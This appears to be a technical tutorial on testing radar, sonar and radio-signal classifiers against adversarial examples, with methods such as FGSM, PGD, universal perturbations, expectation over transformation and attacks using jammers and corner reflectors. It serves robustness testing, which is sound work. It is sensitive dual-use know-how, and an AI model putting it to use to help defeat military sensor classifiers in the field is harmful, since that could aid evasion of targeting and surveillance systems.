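# Adversarial examples against radar, sonar and radio-signal classifiers: how to test for them and defend against them

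## Sensor classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. This change is called the perturbation. In the best-known cases, a pattern too faint for a person to notice is spread over the pixels of a photograph and makes an image classifier name the wrong object. Radar, sonar and radio receivers now pass their data to the same kinds of neural network, which have the same weakness. Opponents of armed forces have strong reasons to exploit it, so testers need to find out beforehand how much a given classifier can withstand.

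Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change to each image that would alter a network's classification, and they found one for every image they tried. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single gradient calculation. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that recognises how a radio signal carries its data. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power cut the network's accuracy by half.

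### What the classifiers recognise

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received by a moving platform into an image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. Its main military use is to find and identify vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into detection, which finds candidate spots in a large scene, and classification, which identifies what is there. The standard test set for classification, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. Recent methods score so high on it that Zhou and colleagues consider it close to saturated. A 2026 successor, ATRNet-STAR, has 194,324 images of 40 types. Ships are the other common target, and *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the classification methods used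 in maritime surveillance.

Long-range radars often have no time to form an image. Instead, they record a range profile, a one-dimensional measure of how strongly the target reflects at each distance along the line of sight. A surveillance radar can use this profile to tell one ship from another, but the profile changes greatly with the angle from which the radar views the target. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) trained a network to identify individual ships from a set of 100. It was right 64% of the time from the profile alone and about 74% when it also received the viewing angle. Anyone testing an attack on such a classifier first needs to measure its accuracy without the attack, or they may attribute errors caused by viewing angle to the attack.

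Moving parts such as rotors, wheels or limbs shift the frequency of a target's echo in a pattern called a micro-Doppler signature. Air defence can use this signature to tell a drone from a bird. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, measured three drone models and four bird species with two radars and found that propeller blades and wingbeats produce clearly different patterns, provided the radar keeps track of phase.

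Other classifiers work on signals that somebody else transmitted. Some recognise a radar's waveform, for instance whether its pulses sweep in frequency. This informs decisions in electromagnetic warfare, according to *ELC* (2026), a paper on classifiers that learn new waveforms without forgetting old ones. Modulation recognition identifies the scheme, such as BPSK or 16QAM, that carries a signal's data, which an eavesdropper has to know before decoding an opponent's traffic. Transmitter fingerprinting identifies one particular radio or radar by its small hardware imperfections, which differ even between units of the same model, so that an intelligence unit can follow it from place to place. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020) note in *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of machine learning on radio signals, that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap consumer devices because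 better hardware distorts the signal less.

Navies classify ships by the underwater sound of their propellers and machinery. Some recent work aims to identify individual vessels, as in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026). Minehunters instead send out sound and classify objects on the seabed from the echoes.

### From antenna or hydrophone to input

A radio or radar receiver amplifies the antenna's signal, filters out unwanted frequencies, shifts the rest down to a low frequency and digitises it. The output is a series of I/Q samples, pairs of numbers (in-phase and quadrature) that record the signal's amplitude and phase over time. Each pair can be written as a complex number, z = I + jQ, whose magnitude, √(I² + Q²), is the signal's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. Hydrophone signals vary slowly enough for a recorder to digitise them directly.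 The processing after digitisation differs between radio, radar and sonar.

| Recognition task | Processing before the classifier | Typical input |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or ships in SAR images | Image formation from many echoes; detection; cropping | Small amplitude image, often 128 pixels across |
| Targets from range profiles | Matched filter, which strengthens echoes shaped like the transmitted pulse; summing across the beam | List of reflection strengths, for example 128 range cells |
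| Targets from micro-Doppler signatures | Fourier transforms of short, overlapping stretches of the echo | Spectrogram (frequency against time) |
| Radar waveforms | Detection; separation of overlapping signals | I/Q samples or a spectrogram |
| Individual transmitters | Detection of single pulses or bursts; scaling | I/Q samples |
| Modulation | Detection; filtering to the signal's band | I/Q samples, or statistics computed from them |
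| Ships from their noise | Filtering; frequency analysis | Spectrogram, spectrum of the noise's rhythm, or raw waveform |
| Seabed objects | Formation of a sonar image; detection | Small image |

Preprocessing matters to a tester because it determines which changes to a signal can reach the classifier. *BladeSEI* (2026), a data set for fingerprinting radars, includes example classifiers for 12 transmitters that take I, Q and magnitude for each pulse. They divide the pulse by its peak, so an attacker gains nothing by making the whole pulse stronger. Most deployed SAR systems discard the phase once the image is formed, so changing only the phase of the finished image has no effect. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (Hinderer, 2022) uses a neural network solely to separate signals from radars that transmit at once from the same direction and at similar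 frequencies. Any error in the separation passes to the classifier that follows. Sonar classifiers also take processed inputs. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) uses the slow rise and fall of a ship's noise, while *Graph Embedding with Mel-spectrograms for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) uses spectrograms whose frequency scale imitates human hearing.

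### The attack as an optimisation

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y for the input x. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard form. The bars stand for a norm, a way to measure size. The maximum norm limits the change to any single value. The Euclidean norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Sadeghi and Larsson prefer it for radio because it corresponds to transmitted power. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific wrong answer and minimises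 the loss for that label instead.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Testers can use this method to measure how strong a perturbation must be to cause a failure, whereas setting a fixed limit lets them measure how often the classifier fails at a given strength.

Neither problem has an exact solution that anyone can compute for a large network, so attacks approximate. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

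x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. The method uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the limit is on power, the attacker keeps the gradient's proportions and scales it to the permitted length.

### A worked example with four input values

Take a linear classifier that separates tanks from trucks using four measured values. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means tank, a negative one truck. The clean input is a tank with a score of 0.5. For a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, the loss for "tank" rises fastest when every value moves against the sign of its weight, so with ε = 0.1 the fast gradient sign method gives:

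| Clean value | Weight | Change | New value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | −1 | +0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | −2 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The effects sum to −0.8, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.3 and the classifier labels the tank a truck. No single change could have changed the label, since the largest moves the score by only 0.3. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly have failed too, because only two of the 16 possible combinations of plus and minus push the score below zero.

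With four values the changes are still fairly large. The total effect equals ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or ε·m·n for n values with an average weight size m, so for a fixed ε it grows with the number of inputs. The radio classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked takes 256 numbers. With 256 inputs and an average weight size of 2, the same shift of 0.8 needs changes of less than 0.002 each. Random changes gain far less from extra inputs because most of them cancel. If all the weights have the same size, a random pattern typically moves the score 1/√n as far as the designed one, or one sixteenth as far for 256 inputs. This is why an adversarial perturbation can be much more effective than ordinary noise of the same power. Szegedy and colleagues found this difference with handwritten digits whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the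 digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Designed perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

For linear classifiers of this kind, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage than the one this method finds. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack also works on deep networks, and they argued that this is because deep networks behave almost linearly around any given input. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from clean images to their adversarial versions and found that it crossed many linear regions, more than a random path tends to cross. Theorists are still studying the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*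 (2026) addresses how common the weakness is.

### Repeated steps and universal perturbations

Because a deep network's gradient changes from point to point, one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any result outside the limit back to the nearest permitted point; under the maximum norm, it clips each value to within ε of the clean one. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will rarely find points with much higher loss, but conceded that isolated ones could exist. Surviving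 the one-step method is weak evidence of robustness, and a test that uses only that method probably understates the damage.

Both methods compute a fresh perturbation for every input. That is awkward for someone who wants to disturb a radio signal as it arrives and does not know in advance what the signal will be. A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation v meant to work on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for it:

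‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ r

where f(x) is the label the classifier assigns, P is the probability over inputs, and r is the share of inputs whose label should change. Their algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current v fails on an image, it computes the smallest extra push that takes that image across the classifier's boundary, adds the push to v, and shrinks v back within the limit. It repeats the pass until v works on enough of the set. On six well-known image networks, a pattern that altered no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of about 250 changed the label of between 78% and 94% of images that had played no part in its construction. These figures count every changed label. A fooling rate in the stricter sense counts only inputs that the classifier had right before the attack, so the two are not directly comparable.

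Sadeghi and Larsson found a faster method for radio signals. They computed the gradient for each of 50 signals, scaled every gradient to the same length, and took the direction along which the gradients vary most (their first principal component). This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the older algorithm, and the resulting attack did more damage at equal power.

### Surrogate models and transferability

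Every formula so far uses the gradient, and computing it requires the classifier's parameters. An attack made with full knowledge of the classifier is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack is made without access to the classifier's internals, usually with a surrogate model. The attacker trains this separate classifier, computes the perturbation on it, and uses the result against the target. Success depends on transferability, the degree to which a perturbation made on one model also misleads another.

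Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker may need few queries to fool a classifier. They sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers, trained surrogate models on the answers, and got misclassification rates of 96% on Amazon's service and 89% on Google's. Perturbations also transferred between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. In modulation recognition, Wong and colleagues describe an attack designed on a neural network that lowered the accuracy of older classifiers by similar amounts, so replacing the network with a simpler method is not a safe defence.

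How well a perturbation transfers varies widely. In the first experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples that always misled the model they were made on misled other models between 2% and 87% of the time. In the tests of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a universal perturbation made on one network, VGG-19, changed at least 53% of labels on each of five others, while one made on CaffeNet changed only 40% on two of them. A single black-box figure in a paper describes one pair of models, and a different surrogate might have given a much higher or lower figure.

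Sadeghi and Larsson report that their attack transferred unusually well. Their surrogate was a plain network without the target's convolutional layers, yet its universal perturbation did about as much harm as the white-box version, even after a random shift in time. However, both networks handled the same 11 modulations in the same 256-number format, and the signals were simulated. A real attacker has to collect signals with their own antenna in a different place, so the surrogate's training data are imperfect from the start, as Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*. Papernot and colleagues sent queries to their target and read its answers, but an attacker on a radio classifier usually has to infer its output from how its owner behaves.

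### How these inputs differ from photographs

An attacker transmitting a perturbation must first account for phase, which has no counterpart in photographs. A signal's phase shifts between transmitter and receiver by an amount that depends on the exact distance and on their two oscillators. Suppose the four values in the worked example were two I/Q pairs. If the perturbation arrives a quarter turn from the phase the attacker intended, it lowers the score by only 0.2, and the classifier still labels the target a tank. If it arrives half a turn off, every sign in the perturbation is reversed and the score rises to 1.3, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. One way to handle this is to optimise the perturbation over many random distortions at once, a technique called expectation over transformation.

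Phase is another reason the size of a perturbation doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. Rotating the phase of a whole signal by 90 degrees moves each sample by 1.4 times its own amplitude, far beyond any limit in the attack literature, but a receiver that corrects for phase, as most do, will still decode every bit. A much smaller, carefully chosen perturbation may cause bit errors.

A change to a photograph counts as small if people don't notice it. Hardly anyone can spot a problem in a list of I/Q samples, and SAR images are not much easier to judge because they have a grainy texture called speckle, tall objects lean towards the radar, and strong reflections appear in odd places. Wong and colleagues conclude that perceptibility in radio has to be defined by what a machine measures, and they propose the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver decodes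 wrongly. Sadeghi and Larsson instead count a perturbation as imperceptible when it is no stronger than the background noise. The bit error rate only makes sense when the attacked signal carries data to a receiver, so it can't be used for radar echoes or ship noise.

In an image experiment, the researcher edits the file that the classifier will read. An attacker in the field can seldom do this either. The perturbation has to travel as a radio wave, a sound or a change to the target itself, and then pass through all the processing between sensor and classifier. Wong and colleagues call edits to the stored input digital attacks and perturbations made in the field physical attacks, and observe that most published work is digital. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on this difference. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram built from overlapping stretches of signal repeat the same information,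 so an attacker who edits its cells freely will usually produce a picture that no real waveform could generate. According to Adesina and colleagues, perturbations designed against a classifier of time-domain signals do not necessarily work on one that takes frequency-domain features, so a test on I/Q samples cannot replace a test on spectrograms.

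## Defining the attacker and the strength of the attack

Before planning a test, the tester has to decide first whose signal carries the perturbation, then what the attacker knows, how strong the perturbation may be and what counts as success. The division into digital and physical attacks is too coarse for this purpose because it does not specify whose signal is perturbed.

### Who makes the change, and where it enters

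*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes three positions from which someone can attack a radio classifier. An attacker with "direct access" edits the data just before the classifier reads them. Nothing distorts the perturbation afterwards, so this is the worst case, but the attacker must already have broken into the receiver's processing. In "self protect", a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna already aligned, but the perturbation also reaches the friendly receiver, which still has to decode the message. In "cover", a separate device transmits the perturbation, for instance one well-powered unit that shields several small radios. The two signals meet only at the eavesdropper's antenna, so the attacker can't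 rely on them being aligned.

Radar requires a fourth position because a radar target need not transmit anything. The radar supplies the signal and the target alters the echo. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with corner reflectors placed on and around a vehicle. These are passive objects made of three plates at right angles that send radar energy back to its source. A target can also carry a jammer. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) considers a jammer that perturbs its own signal so that a radar that classifies jamming mistakes it for another type. This is a case of self protect in which the signal creates false targets instead of carrying a message.

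| Position | What acts on the perturbation before the classifier | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Nothing | Getting into the processing chain |
| Transmitter altering its own signal | Channel, receiver, preprocessing | Keeping the signal useful |
| Separate transmitter | A channel of its own, receiver, preprocessing | Timing and phase |
| Radar target altering its echo | Echo path, matched filter, any image formation | Unknown viewing angle |

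A paper's description of its attack may not reveal where the attacker adds the perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a fingerprinting system for LoRa radios, which are cheap low-power devices. For the attack "in practical settings", they gave the attacker different radios, a different network and a realistic delay before transmission. However, they added the perturbation directly to the spectrogram at the classifier's input. Their results therefore show how much the attacker's knowledge affects the attack's success, but not whether the perturbation would survive transmission.

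### What the attacker knows

Listing each thing the attacker knows is safer than relying on the terms "white-box" and "black-box", which don't fully specify what an attacker knows. Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box attacker has the target's whole training set. Xing and colleagues' black-box attacker knows the format of the classifier's input and has equipment as good as the radar's, but has no access to the model. Adesina and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker working over the air also needs to know the channel to the receiver.

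In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, measured how much knowing the model and training data helps an attacker. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and attacked it using the fast gradient sign method with five levels of attacker knowledge. Without an attack, the network was right 73% of the time.

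| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Accuracy under attack was only ten percentage points higher when the attacker lacked knowledge of the target. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the photographs are so uniform that any surrogate resembles the target. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy under attack by only two more points.

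In radio the gap can be wider. Ma and colleagues made universal perturbations on six networks and tested each one on all six. Success rates ranged from 49% to 90%. The lowest was for a perturbation made on a recurrent network, which reads a signal step by step, and used against a convolutional one. Training the surrogate on a different group of radios made little difference.

An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows the exact input. At one low power level, Ma and colleagues found that perturbations computed for each signal misled two recurrent networks nearly every time. A single universal perturbation of the same power misled one network about 80% of the time and the other about 60%.

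**Timing and frequency.** In one test by Flowers and colleagues, moving the classifier's time window by four samples raised accuracy under attack by 20 percentage points. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate, the smallest they tried, raised it by about ten points. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbations still worked when shifted in time, so the effect of a timing error depends heavily on the type of attack.

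*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu et al., 2020) simulated an attacker with a separate transmitter, whose perturbation fades and shifts in phase on its way to the receiver. A low-power perturbation designed without regard to the channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, even though the attacker knew the model and the input. When the attacker designed the perturbation for the exact channel, accuracy fell sharply, but only at that channel's receiver.

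In earlier simulated reflector attacks on SAR classifiers, the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle in advance and could aim every reflector at the radar. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption by optimising over many angles, and four reflectors still achieved a fooling rate of 69.1%. However, their attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

### How feasible RAND judged such attacks to be

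The experiment on knowledge was part of RAND's study, in which Zhang and colleagues imagined one side searching for a valuable object with cameras, SAR and intercepted signals while the other side tried to hide it. They assumed that the hiding side could not tamper with data inside the searcher's network, because an intruder there could also do more destructive things.

They then tested two ways of delivering patterns computed to stop three detection networks from finding a Jeep. The patterns cut detection to almost zero when they were inserted into the images digitally. When they were printed, laid out in the desert and filmed from a drone, they stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. In the SAR part of the study, reflectors added to the images by computer lowered the detector's score, but retraining the detector on such images restored nearly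 all of it.

The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because they demand too much knowledge and are too hard to deliver. Its results support the claim about delivery much better than the claim about knowledge, because an attacker who knew nothing still brought accuracy down to 18%, which the study itself describes as enough to disrupt operations. The study did not cover decoys or classifiers of radar signals.

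Later work has reduced how much an attacker needs to know, as the reflectors for unknown angles and the attacks on LoRa radios show. But at the end of 2025, Lemeire and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

### Measuring the strength of a perturbation

Image experiments usually set the limit with the maximum norm, and some radar work does the same. Xing and colleagues cap the change to each I and Q value, partly because a transmitter's digital-to-analogue converter has a limited range. But a cap of 0.01 means nothing unless the reader knows how strong the signal is, so most radio papers state a ratio of powers instead. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is

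PSR = 10 · log₁₀(P_δ / P_x)

where P_δ is the average power of the perturbation and P_x that of the clean signal. The two kinds of limit are easy to convert for the fast gradient sign method. It moves every I and every Q value by ε, so the perturbation has a power of 2ε² per sample.

At −14 dB, the perturbation has about 4% of the signal's power (10^(−1.4) ≈ 0.04). Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is about 20% of the signal's (√0.04 = 0.2).

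| PSR | Share of the signal's power | Share of its amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
| −6 dB | 25% | 50% |
| −10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| −14 dB | 4% | 20% |
| −20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 3% |

Some papers turn the ratio round. Flowers and colleagues divide signal by perturbation, so their 10 dB is −10 dB here.

The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the perturbation with the receiver's background noise. As Sadeghi and Larsson note, it follows from the PSR and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), all in decibels:

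PNR = PSR + SNR

At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 14 dB below the signal is 4 dB below the noise. At an SNR of 20 dB, the same perturbation is 6 dB above the noise, or about four times the noise power. A paper that gives only the perturbation-to-signal or perturbation-to-noise ratio should therefore also give the SNR.

Equal ratios may not be comparable if they were measured at different points in the processing or if the inputs differ in duration. Ma and colleagues compute their ratios on spectrogram values after preprocessing, so −30 dB in their paper does not correspond to a transmitter power. Duration matters because a ratio of average powers does not account for the length of the input. Flowers and colleagues trained the same network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest input gave the best accuracy without an attack, but the order reversed once the perturbation rose above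 −15 dB, and the longest input gave the worst.

### How distance changes the ratio

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each leg weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. When the distance doubles, a sixteenth of the echo's power remains, a loss of 12 dB. A jammer on the target transmits its own signal, which travels only one way. A quarter of that signal's power remains, a loss of 6 dB, so the jammer gains 6 dB relative to the echo.

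If the perturbation from such a jammer arrives at −14 dB relative to the echo from 20 km, it will arrive at −8 dB from 40 km and −20 dB from 10 km. When the range doubles, the perturbation drops by 6 dB relative to the receiver's noise and the echo drops by 12 dB, so the classifier will make more mistakes at long range even without an attack. A tester who simulates several ranges therefore has to measure clean accuracy at each one.

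Only attackers with a separate transmitter have the advantage. A reflector's echo weakens with distance at the same rate as the target's, and a radio that perturbs its own signal sends the signal and the perturbation over the same path. In both cases, the ratio of perturbation to signal is the same at every distance. With a separate transmitter, the ratio depends on how far the receiver is from that transmitter and from the device whose signal is being perturbed.

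### Measuring success

Published success figures use several definitions. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right. Under attack, 480 of those 800 become wrong, and 20 of the 200 it had wrong happen to become right:

- Accuracy falls from 80% to 34%, a drop of 46 percentage points.
- The fooling rate is 480/800, or 60%.
- The share of all inputs that are wrong under attack is 66%.

Ma and colleagues use the last definition and call it the success rate. It counts errors that the classifier would have made anyway as successes for the attacker, so in this example the rate would be 20% with no attack. Their classifiers were over 92% accurate, so the distortion in their results is small.

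Targeted success is the share of inputs that receive the specific wrong label the attacker wants, and achieving it takes more power than an untargeted attack. At −30 dB, an untargeted attack by Ma and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while in a targeted attack the classifier attributed only 21.3% of packets to the chosen radio. The targeted attack needed −5 dB to reach 98.9%. Even the 21.3% may overstate the attack's success, because the formula counts every packet that receives the target's label, including any that really came from the target. With ten equally represented radios, a perfect classifier would score 10% without an attack.

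The number of classes can also limit an attack's measured success rate. The universal perturbations in the same study never caused errors on much more than 90% of packets. At high power they pushed the classifier towards labelling every packet as coming from one radio, so the tenth of the packets that did come from that radio were still classified correctly. An attack whose success rate levels off at 90% in a ten-class test may therefore have worked completely.

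Stronger perturbations do not always work better for the attacker. For one 16QAM signal in the tests of Flowers and colleagues, the strongest perturbations misled the classifier only narrowly, while weaker ones worked better. A curve of attack success against perturbation strength shows this effect, which a single number would miss. When a transmitter perturbs its own signal, testers must also report the bit error rate.

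### Comparing with ordinary noise

Any added signal does some harm, so a test needs a control that applies ordinary noise, or another unoptimised change, at the same power and through the same processing. Flowers and colleagues found that a designed perturbation at −10 dB pushed their classifier below random guessing, and that Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, about six times the power, to do as much damage. In the combined test by Ma and colleagues, the perturbation succeeded 81.7% of the time at −18 dB, while noise of equal power succeeded 0.4% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the perturbation's design.

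In other cases, random noise accounts for much more of an attack's success. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) reports an attack that made a radar misclassify obstacles more than 54% of the time. Random noise under the same limit caused misclassification 17% of the time. Without this control, a reader would attribute the whole 54% to the attack's design, although random noise alone achieves almost a third of that rate.

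Noise is not designed to fool the classifier, but it also differs from a designed perturbation in other ways, for example in how its values are distributed. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore adds a second control besides noise, a randomly shuffled copy of the perturbation. Shuffling keeps every value, and so the power, but destroys the order. The designed perturbations cut accuracy substantially, while the two controls did not. When the experimenters added channel noise afterwards, however, accuracy with the universal perturbations was the same as with the channel noise alone. A control run only on clean digital inputs would not have shown this. For attacks that use reflectors, the matching control is to place the same number of reflectors at random.

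A comparison can also make an optimised attack look too weak. RAND's view that cruder methods often work better than adversarial ones is based partly on a test by Zhang and colleagues of a network that identifies speakers by voice. The network was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% under an optimised attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a lower sampling rate. But they used an attack designed to fool speech transcription, and they did not match the power of the static to that of the attack. The test therefore shows that crude interference can defeat such a network, but not how well an attack optimised for that network would have done.

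## Modelling the path from attacker to classifier

A perturbation sent through the air arrives late, rotated in phase, weakened and mixed with noise. The sensor processes it together with the clean signal. A tester has to model these changes to judge whether an attack that works on stored data would also work in the field.

### From the transmitter to the input

Suppose an attacker with a separate transmitter sends a perturbation δ(t) while a receiver records somebody else's signal x(t). In complex notation, the receiver picks up

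r(t) = x(t) + a · e^(jφ) · δ(t − τ) + n(t)

where τ is the delay, φ the phase rotation, a the change in amplitude and n the noise.

Travel time adds only about a nanosecond of delay for every 30 cm. It matters more that attackers rarely know when the receiver starts recording, so τ is in effect random. They can seldom predict the phase either, so *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats it as equally likely to take any value. If the oscillators in the transmitter and receiver differ slightly in frequency, the phase also keeps changing during the recording. A mismatch of 100 Hz shifts it by 36 degrees in a millisecond.

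Walls, vehicles and the ground reflect extra copies of the perturbation towards the receiver, each with its own delay, phase and amplitude. The copies reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, and the pattern changes when anything moves. Radio engineers call this fading. An attacker who has measured the channel can allow for it, as Kim and colleagues do in their channel-aware attacks.

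The receiver then filters out everything outside its band, including any of the perturbation's power that falls there, and samples the rest. Its sampling times seldom coincide with the attacker's, so it records the signal at times between those for which the attacker computed values.

The sensor's processing comes last and acts on the sum of signal and perturbation. If the receiver divides its input by its peak value, a strong perturbation also shrinks the clean signal. A radar's matched filter weakens anything that doesn't resemble the transmitted pulse. For SAR, Lemeire and colleagues treat image formation as linear, which lets them calculate the image of the reflectors separately and add it to the clean one. However, discarding the phase at the end is nonlinear. Two equally strong echoes in the same pixel can cancel completely or double the amplitude, depending on their relative phase.

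A receiver that decodes data corrects for most channel effects, but a classifier often gets the signal before that correction. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, pointed out that the uncorrected effects also change the classifier's outputs for clean signals. A tester therefore has to measure clean accuracy on signals sent over the same path as the adversarial ones.

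### A worked example with an unknown phase

Take a linear classifier whose score for the correct label leads by a margin of 1.0. A perturbation that arrives perfectly aligned lowers the margin by 1.5, so the attack succeeds. If it arrives with a phase error φ, only the aligned part counts:

margin = 1.0 − 1.5 · cos φ

The classifier gets the label wrong when cos φ is greater than 2/3, so φ must be within about 48 degrees of perfect alignment. That range covers 96 of 360 degrees, so if the phase is random the attack works 27% of the time. On stored data, where φ is zero, it would work every time.

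At a wavelength of 10 cm, a phase shift of 48 degrees corresponds to a path difference of 1.3 cm. An attacker would have to know the distance to the receiver's antenna that precisely, as well as the phase of both oscillators.

Doubling the perturbation's amplitude takes four times the power but raises the success rate only from 27% to 39%. No amount of power can raise it above 50%, because the perturbation increases the margin for half of all phases.

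### Expectation over transformation

Attackers who can't control the path can design for its uncertainty instead. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and named it expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of distortions that the perturbation might undergo and maximises the average loss over all of them. For a separate transmitter, the objective is

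maximise E_{t∼T} [ L(θ, g(x + t(δ)), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where t is one random distortion, E the average over T, and g the sensor's processing. At each step, the attacker draws several distortions at random, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. If a transmitter perturbs its own signal, both parts travel together and t(x + δ) replaces x + t(δ).

The method makes the attack more reliable but somewhat reduces its peak effect. In a small example of this tradeoff, a linear classifier has three input values with weights 3, 1 and 1, and the clean margin is again 1.0. The attacker repeats a three-value perturbation in a loop, so a delay only rotates the order of the values. One candidate perturbation has the same proportions as the weights, and the other has three equal values and the same total power.

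| Arrival | Margin lost, shaped like the weights | Margin lost, equal values |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| One value late | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| Two values late | 0.95 | 1.31 |

The perturbation shaped like the weights has the largest possible effect if it arrives on time, but it fails at the other two delays. The perturbation with equal values succeeds at all three delays, though its effect never reaches that maximum. Expectation over transformation selects the equal values because their average effect is larger.

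Averaging doesn't always produce an effective perturbation. In the phase example, cos φ averages to zero over a full circle, so no perturbation lowers a linear classifier's margin on average. A neural network isn't linear and may have perturbations that mislead it at most phases, but there may be none within the power limit.

A perturbation usually has to be stronger to survive a wider range of distortions. Athalye and colleagues made flat images that had to withstand rotation, rescaling and noise, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random views. Patterns on simulated three-dimensional objects, which had to work from any side, succeeded in 83.4% of views, and the average change was about a hundred times larger than for the flat images. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle with such a pattern as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The researchers stress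 that the method doesn't guarantee success outside the chosen distribution of distortions. A paper that uses it should therefore state that distribution, and a tester should also try distortions beyond it.

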